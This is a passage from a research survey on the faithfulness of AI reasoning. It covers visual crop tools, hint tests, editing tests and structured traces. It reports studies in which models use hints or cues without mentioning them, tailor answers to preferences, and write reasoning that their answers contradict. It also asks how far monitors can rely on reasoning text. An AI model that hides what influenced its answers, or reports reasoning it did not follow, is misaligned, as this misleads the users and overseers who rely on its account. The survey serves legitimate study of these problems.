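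The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash answer 1,000 questions from the training data. It got 51.2 percent right from the question alone, 73.5 percent with the original image, and 73.1 percent with the opening reasoning and crop code from the example run in place of the image. This shows how much visual information the text can hold, but a model that had the image wrote that text, and its reasoning may describe the scene. The researchers found the answer itself in fewer than 1 percent of the code blocks, but they did not check the reasoning for it. The test also compares the text with the original image, not with the returned crop.

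The large drops for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B are compatible with the placeholder experiment because the two designs test different things. Corrupting crops during a run tests whether a trained model responds to what it receives, while training without crops tests whether another model can reach the same accuracy by other means. A model can therefore depend on its crops even if another model does just as well without them. The second design can show only that crops are unnecessary for a task, just as Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks with equal attention weights could show only that attention was unnecessary.

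The experiments also used different models. Shao and colleagues left out Qwen3-VL because it had already been trained with image tools, and they did not retrain Mini-o3. They also did not use VisualProbe, the benchmark on which the crop tool helped most in the audit, raising Mini-o3's accuracy from 33.7 to 55.0 percent. If crops supply details that a model can't get from the full image, they should matter on that benchmark. Training Mini-o3 with placeholders and testing it on VisualProbe would be the most informative next experiment. The existing experiment covers one base model, one collection of example runs and one training run per version.

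Both versions later continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts. The version with returned images had stopped calling tools by step 300, while the placeholder version was still calling them at a rate of 75 percent at step 800. In the traces, the placeholder version's requests look like those of a model checking the picture, although the tools never return an image.

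### Training for better crops

Several groups have tried to make the crops more faithful by changing what training rewards. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, the reward for a run is

reward = correct answer + correct format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is higher for runs whose crops are smaller than the average for the same question. Without minimality, the model made its crops sufficient simply by requesting the whole image twice.

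On V*, the trained model scored 61.3 percent for relevance and 75.9 percent for sufficiency, compared with 26.2 and 41.0 percent for Pixel-Reasoner, whose training method it builds on. Its accuracy was 91.1 percent, up from 85.9, but it gained only about a point on the two versions of HR-Bench. The rise in sufficiency is unsurprising because training rewarded nearly the same thing that the score measures. Dependence on the crops increased much less, and most of the model's answers still did not depend on them. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy on V* by 3.66 points, or 7 of 191 questions, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.80.

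Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with what they call a tool-aware reward. A judge model receives the question and the returned crop, but not CodeV's reasoning, and judges whether the crop offers useful evidence. It gives lower scores to very large or cluttered crops. The reward gives more weight to correct answers than to good crops. The table compares CodeV with earlier models on V*. The last column gives the share of all questions for which the model produced both a correct answer and a crop showing something mentioned in the question.

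| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and relevant crop |
|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% |

CodeV matches DeepEyes in accuracy, and its crops are relevant far more often. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, however, CodeV's rate of relevant crops was only 13.3 percent, although it answered 71.3 percent of the questions correctly.

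A model may not use a crop even when the crop is correct, so Hou and colleagues also replaced CodeV's crops with random ones. This changed CodeV's reasoning text in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with 5.2 percent for DeepEyes, and they conclude that CodeV relies on what the tool returns. However, its final answer changed in only 8.9 percent of cases. They found that CodeV often reached the same answer by switching to reasoning in text or by answering directly.

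*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds a check while the model is working. In a second role, the model receives only the question and a crop, and judges whether the crop helps. A helpful crop goes back to the main reasoning with the verdict. For an unhelpful crop, only the verdict and its reason go back, so that the model can correct its request. During training, the reward for using tools grows with the share of helpful calls. The paper reports accuracy comparable to the best earlier models, substantially more faithful tool use and lower running costs.

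Before any training, the FaithEyes paper tested the effect of adding verdicts to existing models. Accuracy on V* rose from 84.3 to 86.2 percent for DeepEyes and from 82.7 to 85.8 percent for Thyme, although DeepEyes lost 2.3 points on the 8K version of HR-Bench. These verdicts came from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and included a short reason, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's description of the crop. The same concern applies less strongly to the FaithEyes model, because its verdicts are additional text that can carry information into the answer.

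All three methods reward or check what a crop contains. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, instead reward the model for using the crop. For each call, they compare the model's probability of the correct answer after the real crop, after random patches, and when it has to answer at once without a crop. A call counts as needed if the real crop does better than answering at once, and as used if the real crop does better than random patches. The second comparison is close to VEG. A call that is both needed and used earns a bonus if the run ends in a correct answer. All other calls receive a penalty of 0.05. Each run has at most six calls, so the penalties total at most 0.3, and a correct run always earns more than a wrong one.

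Their model reached 89.5 percent on V*. On V* and the two versions of HR-Bench, it scored 6.3 to 9.4 points higher than a version trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for its answers. Between 31 and 36 percent of its calls still failed at least one of the two comparisons, compared with averages of 47 to 84 percent for the open models that Peng and colleagues tested alongside it. These results are the best evidence so far that training can improve both accuracy and the actual use of crops, perhaps because it no longer rewards crops that merely look right.

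### Are answer-only rewards the cause?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A run with a useful crop earns the same reward as a run with an unhelpful one if both reach the right answer, so training does not favor the useful crop. They call this a hypothesis and write that testing it properly would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

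Two of the repair studies come close to that. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, the researchers trained versions of their model from the same starting point with different rewards:

| Reward | Relevance on V* | Sufficiency on V* |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| With a bonus for using crops | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| With sufficiency and minimality | 61.3% | 75.9% |

The reward strongly affects what the crops show. But rewarding the model just for making crops produced even worse crops than rewarding only its answers, so the missing incentive is not simply to make crops. These scores measure what the crops show, and the researchers did not report how far the answer-only version's answers depended on its crops.

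The comparison by Peng and colleagues measures whether the model uses its calls, and it suggests that the problem can begin before reinforcement learning. Their starting model had learned only by imitating 6,960 example runs, yet just 10 to 12 percent of its calls were both needed and used. It may have copied the habit from the examples, which came from Mini-o3, a model trained with an answer-only reward. Peng and colleagues also calculated that about two thirds of the credit an answer-only reward would give this model's calls would go to calls that were neither needed nor used. That supports the idea that such a reward encourages a model to keep making these calls, whether or not it caused them at first.

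Answer-only rewards can also lead a model to stop cropping instead of making idle crops. Hou and colleagues found that their model eventually moved towards reasoning in text alone when rewarded only for accuracy. In the placeholder study, the version with returned images also stopped using its tools. DeepEyes, the clearest case of idle crops, earned a bonus whenever a correct run included a tool call. The hypothesis may therefore need a second part, that a model keeps making idle crops when its examples or a bonus encourage it to crop and nothing in the reward depends on what the crops contribute.

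### Open and closed models

The models in these intervention experiments are all small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and open, so researchers can download and run them. Wang and colleagues leave unresolved whether their conclusions extend to closed models such as o3 and o4-mini, where outsiders cannot see the probabilities of individual words or replace the intermediate images. Extrapolating from the open models would be risky because they differ so much from one another. For example, DeepEyes and Mini-o3 started from the same base model, but when given random crops, one was unaffected and the other lost most of its accuracy.

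A developer who connects a closed model to their own crop tool could run part of the audit without access to the model's internals, by turning the tool off or returning random crops and seeing whether the answers change. Measuring VEG would still require the probabilities, and the placeholder experiment would require retraining the model, which only the company that owns it can arrange.

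## Written and structured reasoning in language models

In the crop experiments, mistakes in a model's text changed far more answers than wrong images did. Language models also write reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering questions that involve no image. A chain of thought reads much like a program with its intermediate results, but the model produces each word from everything before it, including the original question, and no interpreter runs the steps.

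Researchers have two main ways to test whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer, both dating from 2023. In a hint test, they put a clue in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. This is a version of the program question, because if the clue changes the answer, the reasoning should include it. In an editing test, they change or shorten the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which is the dependence question.

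### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with biased example questions in the prompt. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the answers agreed with the bias, but the reasoning gave a different explanation and never mentioned the biased examples.

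Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a simpler version. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and asks again. If the model now answers B, its reasoning passes only if it mentions the professor's opinion. The experimenter counts only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three datasets with three kinds of hint, and at least 80 percent of the reasoning failed in every combination.

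Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, more often mention the cues that influence their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed the hints in well under 20 percent of cases, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint. By either account, the models often used a hint without mentioning it. Training that rewarded only outcomes raised disclosure at first, but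 the improvement soon levelled off.

In some newer open models, almost all thinking texts mention the hint, but few or no final answers do. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 93.0 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts mentioned the hint, and none of its final answers did. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 percent of thinking texts and 5.3 percent of final answers. A user who receives only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence. The measured faithfulness also depended on the marking method. One AI judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning in the study faithful, while a pipeline of pattern matching and another model rated 82.6 percent faithful.

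People also want to use reasoning text to detect unwanted influences on a model's answers, but in one study it added little. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested models from eight families that could discover a preference and tailor their answers to it. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then scored each transcript for signs of tailoring. With the reasoning included, the probability that a tailored transcript scored higher than an untailored one was 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The reasoning contributed only 0.010 to 0.019 to this result when the preference came from the user, and made no significant contribution when it came through a tool.

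One possible reason is that a hint takes effect before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that applied simple classifiers to a model's internal numbers before it had produced any reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that had the whole text.

Zaman and Srivastava object that an omitted hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete. Any short text leaves out most of what happens in a large network, and a hint can affect the answer through the text without appearing in it, for instance by making the model list only the evidence for the hinted answer. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those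 answers.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many texts for each question and found that one small model, with the professor hint, had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign of incompleteness. But if every attempt had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89

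A user normally receives one text, which in this example would omit the hint 87 percent of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were metadata or black squares.

### A picture as the hint

Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, used pictures as hints and found the opposite error as well, in which the reasoning credits an influence that seems to have had no effect. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that lists the values in a binary tree, a branching data structure. A programmer can do this by recursion, where the function calls itself, or by iteration, which uses a loop. Each prompt began with one of 288 simple coloured shapes and told the model to choose a strategy while looking at the image. Each model made 20 attempts per shape, and the effect of a shape was

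effect = share of recursive solutions with the shape − share without any image

Without an image, GPT-5.4 always chose iteration. With a red heart, it always chose recursion, so the effect was 1. Most shapes changed nothing.

The researchers then searched the reasoning texts for phrases that credited or dismissed the image. They counted a shape as having an effect if it changed the share by at least 0.10.

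| GPT-5.4's reasoning | Shape had an effect (278 texts) | Shape had no effect (2,826 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the image | 50.4% | 74.7% |
| Dismisses the image | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Doesn't mention it | 32.7% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.4's reasoning cited the image as an influence more often when the image had made no measurable difference. In one example, it described a big pink X as a possible sign that recursion was not allowed and chose iteration.

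The 74.7 percent probably overstates the problem, however. GPT-5.4 chose iteration every time without an image, so no shape could make it choose iteration more often. Even if the pink X pushed the model towards iteration, the measured effect would be 0. The prompt had also told the model to consider the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose recursion 40 percent of the time without an image, so a shape could shift its choice in either direction, and only 19.3 percent of its texts credited a shape that had no measured effect. The models also differ in other ways, so testing GPT-5.4 on a problem where it uses both strategies about equally often would be a better check.

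Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty. The prompt still began with a shape but didn't refer to it, and asked the model to choose by personal preference. Some shapes raised GPT-5.4's share of recursive solutions from 0 to 50 percent, yet none of its reasoning texts mentioned an image. As with the professor's opinion, the reasoning text left out something that shaped the answer, and this result is stronger evidence of such omissions than the pink X.

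### Cutting and editing the text

Lanham and colleagues developed the editing tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the tested model continued from there. The last two columns of the table below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or mistake.

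| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model almost always gave the same answers to school science questions however its written reasoning was altered, but its answers to algebra questions often depended on that reasoning. Results on LogiQA show that reasoning can influence answers without making them much more accurate.

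They also paraphrased the reasoning to test whether the model hid information in its exact wording, as in the Trojan explanations of Jacovi and Goldberg. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against such hidden information in that model. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra computing time.

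Free text makes these results hard to score precisely. In one of their examples, 30 percent of a population own a television, 24 percent of those own at least four, and the right answer is 7.2 percent. After the edit changes 24 to 20, the model correctly works out 6 percent, which isn't among the options, and picks 4.67 percent. The answer changed, but nobody could have said in advance which option it should change to. A test like the one proposed for TbD-net, where erasing one of two cylinders should lower the count to exactly 1, requires a fixed rule that determines the answer from the trace.

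### Checklists, queries and code traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, built such a test, and it is the closest counterpart to intervening on a module program. They chose four tasks in which a language model fills in a structure before it answers:

| Task | Structure | Rule that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a student's chemistry answer | True-or-false checklist | Count the true items |
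| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | Derive "supported" or "refuted" |
| TabFact: check a statement about a table | Formal query | Run the query |
| CRUXEval: predict what a short program returns | Value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation |

Suppose a program takes a number x, sets y to x + 1 and returns twice y. For an input of 3, the model writes that y is 4 and answers 8. The experimenters change the 4 in this trace to a 7 without changing the program or the input. They then place the edited trace at the start of the model's response, so that the model only has to supply the answer. If the answer depends on the trace, it should now be 14.

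Call the model's structure m, its answer y, and the answer that the rule derives from the structure C(m). An asterisk marks the versions after the edit. The two scores are

F_ID = share of examples in which C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of examples in which C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

F_ID measures whether the answer agrees with the model's own structure, even if both are wrong. A model could score well by working out the answer directly and filling in a structure that matches. F_Strong requires agreement before and after the structure is edited, so it cannot exceed F_ID. The difference between them shows how much of the agreement disappears after the edit.

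Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They put the average gap at around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. Averaging the scores of all 12 models gives slightly larger gaps for two of them:

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap | F_Strong as a share of F_ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 points | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 points | 65% |
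| Table statements | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 points | 75% |
| Code traces | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 points | 49% |

The small gap for table statements is misleading because the models' answers seldom matched their own queries before the edit, so there was little agreement for the edit to break. The last column corrects for this and puts table statements close to chemistry grading. Code traces are the worst, since about half of the initially consistent examples failed after the edit.

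The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that usually matched its code traces (F_ID 0.74, the highest of any model), but when someone edited a trace, the answer seldom changed to match (F_Strong 0.16). The gap was much smaller for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had an F_ID of 0.26 and an F_Strong of 0.13. The large model predicted the program's output correctly 71 percent of the time, so it could probably calculate many answers directly from the code, which was still in its input. On chemistry grading, where the grade is the number of true items, its score fell only from 0.83 to 0.70.

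Some of the other low scores may reflect formatting. Under one set of instructions, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on fact-checking was 0, although guessing between the two possible verdicts would get about half of them right. The scoring software probably couldn't find the verdict in the model's output. The experimenters had also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

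### Closing the gap with a tool or with training

F_Strong counts any answer other than the expected one as a failure, whether the model kept its old answer or tried to use the edited structure and made a mistake. To separate these cases, Somov and colleagues had the model pass its structure to an external tool that applied the rule, and took the tool's output as the answer. For most of the eight models in this experiment, the gap then fell below 3 points. The exceptions were mainly small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call, such as Gemma-2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on chemistry grading. The starting gaps in this experiment don't always match those in the main results (for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, they are 63 and 41 points respectively), so the remaining gaps are more informative than the size of the reduction.

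Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. The experiment can't establish this, because the tool also stops the model from answering directly from the claim. The tool receives the checklist but not the claim, just as `len` in a ViperGPT program receives a list of patches but not the photograph. For code traces, they favour the explanation that models bypass the trace, since the larger Qwen models were better at programming but followed edited traces less often than smaller models of other families.

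They also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The better response followed the edited structure, and the worse one kept the original answer. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong on three tasks:

| Task | F_Strong before | F_Strong after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
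| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Table statements | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Code traces | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The gap hardly closed, although they describe the improvement as substantial. F_Strong rose mainly because the model's answers agreed with its own structures more often before any edit. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent while the gap grew by 23 points. For Llama-3.1 8B, no gap shrank by more than 6 points. Preference training therefore reduced the gap much less than the tool did, as one would expect if the model can still get the answer more easily from the original input.

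### When ignoring an error is reasonable

One might object that these tests penalize good judgement. If someone changes y from 4 to 7 in the written reasoning, but the program clearly makes it 4, a model that still answers 8 has answered correctly. A careful person who found a wrong number in their notes would also go back to the source.

The objection is right about the model's competence, but the trace still doesn't explain the answer. The trace now contains a 7, which implies an answer of 14, but the model answers 8. Anyone who relied on the trace to learn where the 8 came from would be misled. The purpose of the structure also matters, because a teacher who corrects an item on a grading checklist needs the grade to change, however confident the model was in its first reading.

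Somov and colleagues found evidence that checking edits against the input doesn't fully explain why models reject them. Besides adding errors to correct structures, they replaced the models' own incorrect structures with correct ones. A model that checks every edit against the input should follow corrections more often than errors, but most models followed the added errors more often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since corrections were possible only on examples the model had already misread, and it may have misread the input again. Still, the result is hard to explain if the models rejected edits mainly because they detected errors in them.

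Changing the instructions gave a more mixed result. One version of the prompt told models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. On fact-checking, this raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B, so part of their earlier failure was probably a sensible response to unclear instructions. But it lowered Qwen-3 8B's score from 0.31 to 0.21, and left that model's score on code traces at 0.30.

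The objection is strongest when a model corrects the error in writing. If it adds "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and continues from there, the text still shows how it reached the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore separate three possible outcomes of an edit: the model corrects the error openly, follows it to a wrong answer, or reaches the right answer as if the error weren't there. Only the last outcome leaves a step in the text that the answer contradicts without comment.

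Open correction was hard to tell from silent recovery. An AI judge sorted the continuations, and changing its instructions moved the measured rate of silent recovery from 4.0 to 89.2 percent. The rate of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, so it is the more reliable result.

### When a task requires the text

Jia and Mu also tested whether reasoning text is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. They took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school word problems, which were easy for it, and in 64.5 percent on a set of harder arithmetic problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12 and 78 percent. The type of edit was the same in each comparison, so it can't explain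 the difference.

Lanham and colleagues had found the same pattern in addition problems. A model's answer depended more on its written reasoning when there were more numbers to add, and less when the model was larger. On seven of the eight standard tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* likewise reports that models depend more on the text for problems that require more computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits Emmons and colleagues and Von Arx with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. Similarly, crops had a large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B only while its answer was still undecided.

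Factors other than difficulty also matter. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed errors in at most 16.8 percent of cases on each of Jia and Mu's three benchmarks, possibly because its training had taught it to check its steps. Their comparison across benchmarks is also less certain than the one for arithmetic, because on the hardest benchmark they put the rate of followed errors at 44 percent in a random sample, but human annotators found 24 percent.

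Jia and Mu left out questions that the models had answered incorrectly, a common choice that can distort a faithfulness score. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the distortion. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct. Then

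score on correct answers − score on all answers = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to occur together. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its answer follows the edit on 64 of those 80 but on only 8 of the other 20. The score is 80 percent on the questions it answered correctly and 72 percent on all 100. Pan and Pan measured a difference of 7.4 points for the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, where a program could calculate the right answer after every edit. They recommend scoring all examples whenever possible.

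Even a text that the model needs can be a poor explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it. A hint can also influence what the text contains. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write three bad arguments for B, and those arguments decide the answer, the text will pass an editing test and fail a hint test. Whether a model needs the text also depends on the model. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing anything down, and their text on those tasks becomes a weaker guide to how they reached the answer.

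### Module traces and written reasoning compared

Module networks and language models are both prone to unfaithful traces when training rewards only the answer and the model can reach that answer without using the trace. A language model can answer without using its checklist because it still has access to the claim, much as the 2020 Layer-count network could answer without using its `find` module.

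The designer of a module network can choose wiring that forces the network to compute its answer from the last displayed boxes, as in Sum-count. An ordinary language model doesn't offer this choice, because it can refer back to the question at every word, whatever it has already written. Instructions and training can change how much it relies on its written reasoning, but it can still use the question directly.

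To close that route, a developer has to change the system around the model. Somov and colleagues did so with their tool, and systems that execute programs use an interpreter. Lanham and colleagues mention another method, in which a language model selects statements from a passage, then draws conclusions from them in a separate context that doesn't contain the rest of the passage. Each call to the model then works like a module with restricted inputs. The guarantee has the same limits as in a module network. The answer must come from the selected statements, but they may be the wrong ones, and nothing shows how the model selected them.

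Readers can check what written reasoning means more easily than they can check whether a module does what its name says. Designers choose a module's name before training, so researchers needed thousands of hand-drawn boxes, or a simulator that supplied every object's position, to test whether `find[dogs]` finds dogs. A language model learns words from their ordinary use, and a reader can compare a statement such as "y is 4" directly with the program. Researchers can also paraphrase a text to remove a hidden code. The nearest equivalent for an attention map would be to round every weight to 0 or 1 before passing the map to the next module.

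It is harder to establish what a language model's text should have contained. In a small module network, a researcher can list every input of every step and work out which routes exist. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is no independent record of a language model's underlying reasoning, so every current measure is a proxy.

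Forcing the answer through the display tends to lower accuracy in language models too, as it did in Sum-count. With the external tool, the average accuracy of the 12 language models stayed about the same on chemistry grading but fell from 59 to 50 percent on fact-checking, from 40 to 30 percent on code, and from 49 to 28 percent on table statements. Badly written tool calls probably caused some of that loss. The rest is what one would expect when a model that writes a faulty query can no longer get the right answer by reading the table directly.
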